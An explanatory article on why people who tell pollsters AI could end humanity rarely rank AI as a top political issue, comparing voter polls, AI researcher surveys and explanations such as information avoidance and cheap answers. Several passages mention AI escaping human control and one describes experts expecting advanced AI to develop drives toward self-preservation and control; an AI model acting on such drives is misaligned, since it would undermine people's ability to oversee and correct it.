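# Why People Who Say AI Could End Humanity Rarely Act or Vote on It

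## What is the gap between concern and action?

Many of the researchers who build artificial intelligence (AI), and a sizeable part of the public, tell survey-takers that AI could end humanity, usually because they worry that AI systems will escape human control and cause harm. Few of them rank AI among their main political concerns, and few seem to vote on it or live differently because of it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), published by the American online magazine The Argument, measures this mismatch directly. The magazine polled 3,008 registered voters nationwide between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Of these, 27% said human extinction because of AI was likely, and 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of the sample, or about 750 people, called extinction likely but did not list AI as a top issue.

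Because the same people answered both questions, their answers can show whether expecting extinction and ranking AI highly go together. Separate polls with different samples could not have shown this. If one had found the 27% and another the 6%, all of the 6% might have been people who expect extinction, or none of them. The share who expect extinction without ranking AI highly would then be somewhere between 21% and 27%, which is a gap in either case.

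If 27% of voters called extinction likely and 25% did so without listing AI in their top two, then about 2% did both, which leaves about 4% who listed AI without calling extinction likely. So roughly 7% of the voters who expect extinction listed AI, against 5% or 6% of everyone else. If the two answers were unrelated, the expected overlap would be 1.6%. Because the figures are rounded, the true overlap could be anything from 1% to 3%. At 3%, voters who expect extinction would be nearly three times as likely as others to list AI; at 1%, they would be less likely to. Across this range, about nine in ten or more of them left AI out of their top two.

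Separate polls also tend to measure different things. In September 2026, 73% of respondents to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expressed concern about a potential threat to human survival. In June, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 2,000 registered voters to name the most important political issue "in just a few words". About a third named the economy, and AI had no category of its own in the results. The gap between these two polls is far wider than the one The Argument found, but much of the difference comes from method. Quinnipiac asked about concern, which people can feel about something they think unlikely. It also used a closed question, which names the issue or lists the possible answers, while Napolitan used an open question, which people answer in their own words. Closed questions make agreement easy. For example, *Most Americans think artificial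 intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about 8 in 10 adults in an October 2026 AP-NORC poll said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control.

Pollsters also ask about different outcomes. The Argument reported on extinction alone, while the survey behind *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covered "extinction or severe disempowerment". Below, "AI catastrophe" means either human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by AI. A person's stated probability is the number they give when asked how likely such a catastrophe is, and individual answers run from near zero to near certainty. The 27% is the share of voters who said "likely", not a stated probability, and some of those voters might put the chance at 55% and others at 95%.

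Salience means how much an issue is on people's minds and affects their choices. A voter may hold a firm opinion on AI and never think of it when voting. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to communicate AI risk, says that the public broadly favors strong regulation of AI but ranks the issue low against others. It adds that when salience is low, elites and institutions determine policy more than any popular mandate does, so an opinion that most people share can have little effect.

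Listing AI as a top issue is still a survey answer, so the poll by The Argument shows a gap between two things people say. Its headline, with "don't care", also overstates the result, because a voter who could pick only two issues may have ranked AI third. The attitude-behavior gap, in the strict sense, is the difference between what people say they value or fear and what they do, so measuring it requires observing their behavior.

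Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, measured the gap between intention and action on a related concern, the effect of AI and automation on jobs. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and offered them a choice of three petitions about the technology, one optimistic, one pessimistic and one balanced. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one. When the survey ended with a link to the real petition on Change.org, about 3% of the sample signed, or roughly one for every fourteen who had said they would. Some of the drop must have come from people wanting to finish the questionnaire or not wanting to sign publicly. Scaled up to the whole population, the economists calculate, 3% would still come to 6.8 million signatures in the United States alone. But signing a petition is about as small as a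 political act can be, and these petitions concerned jobs, which people find easier to picture than extinction.

Such numbers may reflect latent concern, which people express when asked but which does not yet guide what they do. The term implies that the concern will eventually guide action, and observers disagree about whether that will happen with AI. The Argument's director of political data, Lakshya Jain, compares AI with abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights across the United States, was unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court had overturned it. *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, offers social media as the opposite precedent, since Americans have disliked it for ten years and no meaningful political action has followed.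 In the survey that the post discusses, AI came 29th among the issues people thought important. Until an event prompts people to act, latent concern looks the same as concern that will never affect what they do.

### Four explanations

Why would someone call extinction likely and then rank something else higher? There are four main candidates.

One possible explanation is that people believe in the danger but avoid thinking about it because it is unpleasant. Psychologists and economists use the term "information avoidance" for choosing not to learn or think about something even when the information is freely available. A voter like this answers honestly when asked about the danger but changes the channel when it comes up on the news. A similar pattern appeared during the Cold War. Fiske's *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* reviewed survey data on ordinary adults and found a discrepancy between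 what they believed about the horrors of nuclear war and how little they felt or did about it. This discrepancy alone does not establish avoidance, because it is the same gap between belief and action that avoidance is meant to explain.

One view is that people who tell pollsters AI could end humanity may not believe it, and so have no belief to avoid. Their answers have no consequences for them, and nobody checks whether they are sincere. According to The Argument's *How our surveys work*, the magazine designs its polls to take the median respondent no more than six minutes, and its fieldwork company discards anyone who finishes in under 30% of the median time or gives the same answer throughout. These rules catch people who click at random, but not a voter who reads the question properly, has never considered it before, and picks whatever sounds right. When The Argument's *Americans want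 artisanal code* reported that voters favored a ban on AI replacing software engineers by 44% to 41%, one reader objected that 85% of the public could not possibly have an opinion on such a narrow topic.

Survey answers can also be expressive responding, in which people signal a feeling or a loyalty rather than report a belief. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026, the share concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. For part of that period, a Republican president was resisting calls to slow AI down, so some liberals may have been expressing their view of him. They may equally have learned something about AI, or trusted different people.

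A third possibility is that people answer sincerely but do not hold the belief in the way they hold beliefs about traffic or rent. Philosophers and anthropologists call this a reflective belief, one that a person accepts and repeats but does not draw on when acting. Plenty of people sincerely say that money does not buy happiness and still take the better-paid job. Unlike someone who gives a pollster an insincere answer, someone with a reflective belief in AI catastrophe would say the same thing to a friend the next day.

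Finally, people may fully believe that AI could end humanity but have little reason or means to act on that belief. They may think the danger is real but decades away, or that one vote or signature cannot affect it. They may also find no candidate to vote for on this issue. Ortutay and Sanders note that few Americans think either major party has an advantage in handling AI, and Battiston and colleagues observe that parties in Europe and the United States have given the subject little prominence in their platforms. A voter who expected catastrophe but saw no difference between the candidates on AI would sensibly choose between them on other issues, such as grocery prices.

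More than one of these explanations can be true. The 750 or so voters in the gap may include some who dread the subject and some who gave it only a few seconds' thought. Both can also be true of the same person, since people are especially likely to avoid thinking about a danger they can do nothing about. So the useful question is how much of the gap each explanation accounts for. If a pollster found a way to reward accurate answers and the 27% fell to 18%, a third of the original answers would look as if they were given with little thought, and the other two thirds would still need explaining.

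### What each explanation predicts

The explanations come apart when circumstances change. The predictions below follow from the logic of each account, taken on its own.

| Explanation | Pollsters reword the question | Answers carry a cost | Someone offers information | A visible event occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Answers hold steady, though vivid wording makes more people skip the question | Answers hold steady | Many people turn it down, even when it is free | Concern jumps while the event is hard to ignore, then sinks |
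| Cheap answers | Answers swing widely | Fewer people call catastrophe likely | People shrug, or echo the latest message | Answers jump and behavior barely moves |
| Beliefs never really held | Answers hold steady while the idea stays recognizable | People keep the answer but give up nothing for it | People agree and carry on as before | Some people start to act, because the danger now touches daily life |
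| Beliefs held without reason or means to act | Answers hold steady | People keep the answer and pay only where paying could help | Facts about the danger change little; a workable way to help changes behavior | People act if the event brings the danger nearer or opens a way to act |

Researchers can test whether people mean what they say, for instance by paying them for accurate answers. They can also test whether a belief moves people to act, by asking for time, money or a signature. The petition experiment was the second kind of test, and its drop from 43% to 3% fits several rows of the table. Those who did not sign may never have meant to, may have meant it only idly, or may have decided on reaching the page that a petition would achieve nothing. Voting similarly asks more of people than answering a poll. When The Argument launched its polling project, it pointed out that referendums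 on gun control suggest the policy has no mass constituency at the moment, whatever the polls show.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed 89 people at Harvard University in March 2026, before and after a talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that advanced AI would kill everyone. Their median stated probability of catastrophe, if AI development went on unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who had known little about the topic, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while among self-described experts none raised their estimates and 20% lowered them. The large shift among newcomers suggests that their initial estimates were not firmly held, which fits the view that people answer such questions without much commitment. But people who answered sincerely could also have changed their minds after hearing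 a new argument. The study can't show whether people avoid information about AI risk, because everyone in it had chosen to attend. A test of avoidance would have to count the people who heard about the talk and stayed away, and find out why.

Visible events are the weakest test of the explanations. Three of the four accounts allow for a burst of action after a disaster, and polls would show a burst of alarm even if people answered without much conviction. Researchers could tell the explanations apart by checking whether the concern lasts after news coverage fades, and whether people act only where the event has given them something to do. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the June poll with Jain for The Argument, asked what would change how salient AI is to the public, and worried that it would take a crisis.

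## How likely do AI researchers and the public say a catastrophe is?

The typical AI researcher surveyed puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Leaders in AI safety typically say 25%, though for a catastrophe of any cause. Among the American public, 73% expressed concern in one poll, and 53% called the destruction of humanity likely in another. These are shares of respondents rather than estimates of the chance of catastrophe, and comparing them with the researchers' figures requires knowing what each survey asked and whom it reached.

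### The AI Impacts survey

The researcher figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In October 2023 its staff wrote to around 20,000 people, everyone they could find contact details for who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. They paid people to take part, and 2,778 (about 15%) did. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and Katja Grace, who leads it, wrote in the group's October 2025 *FAQ* that the new results were coming soon. But in November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 2023 answers as the human benchmark for 241 AI models' answers to one of the survey's questions.

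Each respondent met the subject twice. One question told them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The other question asked directly about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and came in three versions, which AI Impacts assigned at random. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report these results:

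| What respondents gave a probability for | Number answering | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence has an "extremely bad" long-run effect, "e.g. human extinction" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |
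| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The median for loss of control is twice the median for AI ending humanity in any way, even though loss of control is only one of those ways and so can't be likelier than all of them together. The last column suggests that the difference is smaller than it looks. The share answering 10% or more was 47% for the broader question and 51% for loss of control, and because people tend to answer in round numbers, that was enough to raise the median from 5% to 10%.

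The mean estimates are well above the medians because a minority of researchers give very high numbers. The mean was 9% for the "extremely bad" outcome and 16.2% for the general extinction question, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives 14.4% for the version of that question with a 100-year limit. It also lists the estimates of well-known figures in the field, which range from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The median therefore describes the typical researcher, while the mean is closer to the estimate an outsider would reach by giving every researcher's answer equal weight.

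Researchers' estimates of the risk did not rise when they began to expect advanced AI sooner. In the 2022 survey, respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, and in the 2023 survey they moved that date to 2047. The mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%, where it had been since 2016. People who judged the danger by how much time remains to make AI safe would probably have raised their estimates, though it is consistent to expect a technology sooner without thinking it more dangerous.

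The researchers also show a version of the gap between concern and priority. AI Impacts gave some of them the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI would do exactly what people asked for rather than what they wanted. Of those asked, 54% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, but the group did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Still, 70% of respondents wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more than it did.

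AI researchers may have become more willing to slow AI development since 2023. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, 35% told AI Impacts that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two questions differ enough that some of the rise could come from the wording.

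### Does the survey exaggerate the risk?

Several AI researchers have criticized how a survey asked about these risks. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that some of them make respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher expects, and that almost any answer could then support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions mention extinction without specifying how it would happen.

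Other critics question whether the sample is representative. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that the people who answer emailed surveys are mostly junior or eager to be heard. AI Impacts has also received money from backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence.

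AI Impacts has good replies to the concern that its sample was biased. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so worried researchers had little way of knowing that the survey would cover it. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. AI Impacts calculates that the medians would still be 5% even if everyone who dropped out or skipped a question had been among the least worried. Grace and her colleagues also found that senior and junior researchers gave similar answers. Some groups responded less often than others, but these gaps would bias the results in different directions. Women took part at about two thirds of the usual rate and expected less extreme outcomes. People who took their first degree in Asia also took part less often, but they gave higher probabilities of catastrophe.

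A response rate of 15% means that 85% of the people invited did not answer, but large surveys of specialists often do no better. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) received responses from more than 4,000 AI researchers, at a response rate that AI Impacts puts at 4%.

The best evidence that campaigners about AI risk didn't skew the sample comes from respondents who had hardly considered the subject. AI Impacts asked people how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave a median chance of catastrophe of 5%, the same as everyone else.

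But this result also supports the critics' view. The survey's example of "very little" was "I can't remember thinking about this." Someone who can't remember thinking about a question and then answers it with 5% is probably making the number up on the spot. Dietterich told Scientific American that he doubted most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and these answers support his doubt. They also fit the explanation that survey answers take little effort, even for experts.

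The critics are partly right about how the questions were framed. Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist when they answered the question about long-run effects, but that question drew the lowest share of answers at 10% or more, so the assumption does not seem to raise the estimates. Van Erven's complaint holds for most of the questions, since only the loss-of-control version names a cause. That version drew higher answers. Grace concedes that nobody can tell from the results how much of the 5% is literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other disasters, and she thinks extinction may be only a small part of what they had in mind.

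AI Impacts argues that money for such surveys is easy to find, so it has little reason to please a donor. This is a fair response to the charge of deliberate slanting, but it is weaker against the criticism that people who already take extinction seriously will write questions about it. Grace defended including those questions in Scientific American, saying that at least one survey ought to ask them.

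### How the answer changes with the sample

In February 2026 the organizers of an invitation-only meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety surveyed the people due to attend and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. The median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

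These leaders gave a higher estimate than the researchers in the AI Impacts survey partly because people rarely make a career of a danger they think negligible. The question they were asked was also broader, because it did not mention AI. One respondent had nuclear war in mind, and another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humanity would permanently lose control of its future. The 25% figure is therefore a reasonable guide to the beliefs of the people most committed to the cause, but a poor guide to those of experts in general.

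Even these people leaned very slightly toward spending less of the field's resources on preventing takeover by misaligned AI, with a mean of −0.14 on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). They wanted more spent on preventing people from using AI to seize power, with a mean of +0.78. Some may have read the question as dividing a fixed budget, which would force cuts somewhere. Either way, a person can think a danger is very serious and still believe that additional money would do more good elsewhere.

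Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, give much lower numbers. Karger and colleagues (2023), whose results Grace and colleagues summarize, asked for the probability that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. Superforecasters gave a median of 0.38%, and AI experts gave 3%. The question covered only extinction, which explains some of the difference from the AI Impacts survey but surely not the whole gap between the superforecasters and the safety leaders.

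To find out what causes such disagreements, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, of whom 111 responded. Most of those emailed were authors at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Field also included about 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 LinkedIn contacts and the AI safety researchers at a fellowship in Cambridge. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9%, or about ten people, were safety researchers.

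The surveyed experts' opinions fell into two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophic risk is generally overstated. People in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives toward self-preservation and control. Many respondents held some views from each cluster, but the pattern suggests that experts disagree about the probability of catastrophe largely because they disagree about what kind of thing an advanced AI would be.

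Those who saw AI as a tool also knew less about AI safety research. Field tested respondents' familiarity with concepts such as instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AIs with very different goals would pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Some 63% of all respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. The least concerned were the least familiar with such concepts, and Field concludes that explaining the basics better would help people take the risk seriously.

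Concern could also lead to familiarity, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The ten or so safety researchers, mostly from the one fellowship, were both highly familiar and highly concerned, which would strengthen the correlation in so small a sample. In the much larger AI Impacts survey, people who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those from people who had not. Familiarity seems to matter, but perhaps less than Field's clusters suggest.

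Field also found that 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. The overlap would also be unsurprising if saying that researchers "should be concerned" commits people to little.

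### Worry, likelihood and probability

Pollsters rarely ask the public to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. They usually ask how worried people are or whether a catastrophe is likely, and the three kinds of question give very different results.

| Kind of question | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How worried are you? | US adults, September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
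| Is it likely? | US adults, October 2025 | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| Is it likely? | US registered voters, May and June 2026 | 27% likely |
| What is the probability? | AI researchers, October 2023 | Median of 5% or 10% |
| What is the probability? | AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Median of 25%, any cause |

The 73% in the Quinnipiac University Poll combines the 38% who were very concerned and the 35% who were somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all. These answers reflect both how likely people think an event is and how bad they think it would be, as Grace and colleagues point out about their own questions on concern. The words "could potentially" also make it easier to express concern.

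Quinnipiac's respondents were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33%). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published the same month, reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but that includes harms far less severe than the end of humanity.

Asking people how likely a catastrophe is leaves out how severe it would be, but respondents must still decide for themselves what "likely" means. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 US adults from October 2025, in which 53% said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. About eight months later, a poll by The Argument found that only 27% of voters called extinction likely. Differences in the polls' wording or samples must explain much of the drop, because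 public warnings about AI did not become rarer in the meantime.

In mid-September 2026, the polling company Public First asked 2,064 US adults for *Politico* about the risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called the risk "almost certain", 20% significant and 26% moderate. The result could be summarized as 63% or 17%, depending on whether the summary includes everyone who saw at least a moderate risk or only those who answered "almost certain". That answer is also ambiguous, since it might mean that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or only that the risk almost certainly exists. Responses did not vary much by political preference, with 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk.

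One person can give all these answers without changing their mind. A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will end humanity could tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, Public First that the risk is significant, and The Argument that extinction is not likely.

The researchers' answers also allow a rough estimate of how many would have called extinction or a similar disaster likely, if "likely" means a chance of at least 50%. On the general extinction question, the mean was 16.2%, and 47% of researchers answered 10% or more. If a share *p* of all the researchers answered 50% or more, the mean must be at least 0.5*p* + 0.1(0.47 − *p*), so *p* cannot exceed about 29%. The true share is probably well below this, because the calculation assumes that everyone else gave the lowest answer they could. So at least seven in ten researchers would have said that such a disaster was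 not likely, though nearly half of all researchers gave it at least a one-in-ten chance.

A voter who put the chance of extinction at 10% would also have an excellent reason to care about AI policy, but would probably not have been among the 27% who told The Argument that extinction was likely. Counting only people who call extinction likely therefore leaves out some who have reason to act.

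## How high does AI rank when people choose what matters most?

AI ranks low when Americans choose what matters most. About 1% or fewer mention technology of any kind when asked to name the country's biggest problem in their own words. When pollsters include AI in a list of issues and let voters pick two, 4% to 6% pick it. These results depend on the format of the question as well as on opinion.

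### Gallup's open question

Every month the polling company Gallup phones at least 1,000 American adults and asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Gallup sorts the answers into categories, and the one closest to AI is "advancement of computers/technology". In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, this category was at 1% in April, August and September 2026 and below 0.5% in all other months from January on. It was below 0.5% in November 2025 and at 1% in December, according to figures Gallup (2026) reported with its May results.

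Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults in July, so a share below 0.5% means fewer than six people. In a sample of 1,000, one extra answer can turn "less than 0.5%" into "1%", so the August and September figures may not reflect a rise. Allowing for rounding, the average from November 2025 to September 2026 was between 0.2% and 0.9%. The technology category also reached 1% in one month of a 2021–22 Gallup table, before ChatGPT was released. If the AI boom has made more people name technology as the top problem, the change is too small to detect in this series.

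Forecasters on the site Metaculus estimated that 1.15% of Americans would name technology as the top problem by the end of 2025. Gallup's December figure was 1%.

The category is an imperfect measure of concern about AI. It can include people who object to smartphones or to computers in general. It may also miss some people who have AI in mind, since Gallup could file "AI is taking our jobs" under unemployment, which drew 1% in September. Another 5% gave answers that Gallup grouped as "other non-economic". Even if every answer in all three categories had been about AI, which is surely far from true, the total would be only about 7%. None of the categories separates people who fear extinction from people who fear losing their jobs.

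Hardly anyone mentioned AI, even though people could name it alongside another problem, such as grocery prices. Gallup records several problems if people mention several, and the July answers add up to 133%.

In September, 31% named an economic problem, 30% named the government or poor leadership, and 10% named immigration. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) describes a Gallup survey of 107 countries in which politics came first in only nine, including the United States.

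Other large dangers also score low. Climate change, pollution and the environment together drew 1% in September, terrorism drew 1%, and cancer, diseases and viruses drew less than 0.5%. Anyone who attributes AI's low score to something special about AI, such as its novelty or its resemblance to science fiction, would therefore have to explain why more familiar dangers score no better.

### What does an open answer measure?

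Survey researchers faced the same puzzle over nuclear war in 1986, when Howard Schuman, Jacob Ludwig and Jon Krosnick compared open and closed questions about it and asked what an open answer measures. A person who names a problem unprompted might think it is the most serious one, or might just have it on their mind that day.

Gallup asks about a problem "facing this country today", which favors current problems. Someone who expects AI to end humanity in 2045 could reasonably think the question excludes that threat, because it is in the future and global. That person would name something else, even if they were answering honestly and had AI in mind.

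Answers can change quickly once a danger becomes current, as they did with war. In February 2026 less than 0.5% of Gallup's respondents named war in the Middle East, but 5% did in March and 8% in April. Over the same months the share who named war in general, or the fear of it, rose from 1% to 5%, before falling back to 2% by September. The shares rose because a war was now in the news, and probably not because people had thought war harmless in February.

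Gallup's polling on jobs shows that many people worry about a problem without considering it the country's biggest, so the open question can miss much of their worry. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier. Yet in both August and September, technology and unemployment together drew no more than about 3% of answers to the open question. The open question also went to adults who don't work, but that can't account for a difference this large.

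The economy still seems to come first when people are asked about the campaign instead of today's problems. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked people which one issue they most wanted to hear their local candidates for Congress talk about. This wording leaves more room for AI catastrophe than Gallup's does, because a candidate can talk about a danger that is still years away. But Butler (2026) reported in *Economic issues are driving voter choice in 2026 midterms* that most voters wanted to hear about economic issues, particularly prices.

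### When AI is on the list

Few voters choose AI as a top issue even when a poll lists it as an option. In a July 2026 poll for the news outlet Puck (2026), voters chose the most important and second most important issues facing the country from a list of 16, shown in random order, that included AI. AI was the first choice of 2% and the second choice of another 2%. Its combined 4% tied with taxes, slightly behind the environment and climate change (6%) and far behind political corruption (30%) and the cost of living (45%).

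Careless answers could explain a good part of AI's 4%. If everyone had picked two issues at random, each issue would have received 12.5%. Drug abuse received 2%, which could have been almost 2.5% before rounding, so up to about 20% of respondents could have picked at random. They would have added up to 2.5 points to AI's total, more than half of it. This upper limit assumes that nobody chose drug abuse on purpose.

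People seem more likely to choose AI when it is on a list. In the same month, fewer than 0.5% of Gallup's respondents named technology, while at least three times that share chose AI first from Puck's list, even allowing for rounding. Some of the difference may come from careless picks, or from Puck polling voters while Gallup polled all adults. But the difference is less telling than the 96% of Puck's respondents who chose two other issues from a list that included AI. If AI scored poorly in Gallup's poll only because people had forgotten about it, listing it should have raised its share much more.

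The poll by The Argument, which also let voters choose two issues, gave AI 6%. The two-point difference is small for polls that used different lists of issues at different times. In both polls, voters might have chosen AI because of jobs, deepfakes or a child's homework, so the share who chose it because they fear extinction must be smaller than 4% or 6%.

Politicians can't always ignore an issue that few people rank first, because those few may care enough to vote on it. Abortion and gun rights each received 2% in Puck's poll, half as much as AI, but both issues have organized voters, and the two parties have long-established positions on them. AI's low rank may matter less than the lack, so far, of a bloc of voters known to punish candidates over it.

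Senior congressional staff did not expect AI to matter much to voters either. In the April survey for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6% of them put "artificial intelligence/data centers" among the three issues that would matter most to voters in November (7% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans), while 93% chose inflation and the cost of living. Their guess about AI was close to what voters said, though staff are not always good judges of the public. Only 5% chose voting rights and protecting democracy, while 19% of voters in Puck's survey put the state of democracy in their top two.

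Some pollsters leave AI off the list of issues voters can choose from. In Rasmussen Reports' *Midterms 2026* (2026), 48% of likely voters said the economy would matter most to their vote, 17% said immigration and 11% health care. AI was not among the five other issues, the lowest of which was energy policy at 1%, and the eight together account for 95% of voters. A voter who cared most about AI had to choose something else or give no answer. Such a poll isn't evidence that voters think AI is unimportant, though it does suggest that the pollster didn't expect many to choose it.

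AP-NORC asked about AI before the November midterms. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that the economy and living costs ranked well above AI.

### Why ratings run so much higher

Many election polls have people rate issues one at a time, so they can call several issues important without choosing between them. Gallup (2024), for example, read people a list of issues and asked whether the candidates' positions on each would be extremely, very, somewhat or not important to their vote. Among registered voters, 90% said extremely or very important for the economy, 85% for democracy, and 83% for terrorism and national security.

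Gallup's poll of 29 October 2026 covered 11 issues. According to 每经网's *最新民调：美国选民对中期选举关注度创历史新高* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, 50% of Americans called the economy extremely important, 50% said the same of health care, and 47% of the situation in Iran. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did. If people had to choose a fixed number of issues, voters in one party could choose some more often only by choosing others less often. Ratings have no such limit, so they partly reflect how strongly people feel about politics in general.

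Pew's October poll also used ratings. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reported that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. EconoTimes' *October Poll Finds Economy and Living Costs Nearly Tied for U.S. Midterms* (2026) described another October survey, of 1,119 adults, in which 85% cited the economy, 84% living costs and 64% the war with Iran. We can learn little about AI from the leading issues in such polls, because AI might have rated fairly high and still finished outside the top three, or the polls might not have included it.

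AI can do very well in a rating. The AP-NORC question on keeping AI under human control, which Ortutay and Sanders reported, is an example. It concerned a goal for government and not a reason to vote for anyone, so it isn't directly comparable with Pew's. It does show how far a question about AI alone can move the result:

| How people answer | The economy | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Name a problem in their own words (Gallup, July) | 28%, all economic problems | Under 0.5%, all technology |
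| Pick one issue from a list (Puck, July) | 29% for the cost of living, 9% for jobs and the economy | 2% |
| Pick two issues from a list (Puck, July) | 45% for the cost of living | 4% |
| Rate one thing at a time (Pew and AP-NORC, October) | 84% call it very important to their vote | About 80% call human control of AI extremely or very important |

The same opinions can produce every figure in the last column. Consider a voter who cares most about prices, then health care, then immigration, then AI. This voter would probably name prices to Gallup, and would choose prices and health care in Puck's poll. Asked to rate all four, the same voter might call each of them very important. If most of the public were like this, AI would score close to zero in the first three rows and close to 100% in the last, even if everyone answered honestly.

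Pollsters also differ in whether they ask what matters to the country or to a person's vote. Answers about votes depend partly on the candidates. In the July survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 51% of adults said they agreed with neither party on AI policy, which could lower AI's score when pollsters ask about votes but not when they ask about the country.

Polls that make people choose are the most useful for measuring the gap between concern and priority. Ratings show little about what a person would give up for an issue, and answers to Gallup's open question reflect both priority and whatever is in the news. Puck and The Argument offered voters AI as an option and made them leave out most of the other issues. The resulting figures of 4% and 6% are the best estimates of how many voters give AI high priority for any reason, though careless picks may have inflated both.

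### AI researchers in their own words

Experts also seem to rarely bring up existential risk unless asked about it. In the University College London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, about 3% of AI researchers reportedly named it in their own words. When the AI Impacts survey asked about extinction directly, 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause it or similarly severe disempowerment.

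The 3% is in one respect lower than it looks, because it comes from a survey about AI whose respondents know the subject well. In Gallup's poll, AI competes with inflation, immigration and everything else that troubles Americans. In this survey, existential risk competed only with other worries about AI, and still few people mentioned it.

Most of those who left it out were not necessarily inconsistent. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% presumably thinks that many lesser harms are much more likely, and some of those are already happening, so it would be natural to name one of them when asked for a worry. The first worry someone gives in an open answer does not show how likely they think extinction is, and it can't be predicted from that probability either.

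The two surveys reached different people, and both had low response rates. But suppose their respondents held broadly similar views. Even if everyone who named existential risk unprompted was among the 47%, that would leave 44% of researchers who give catastrophe at least a one-in-ten chance and don't bring it up. That is more than nine in ten of the researchers who put the risk that high. Among voters who told The Argument that extinction was likely, about the same proportion left AI out of their top two issues.

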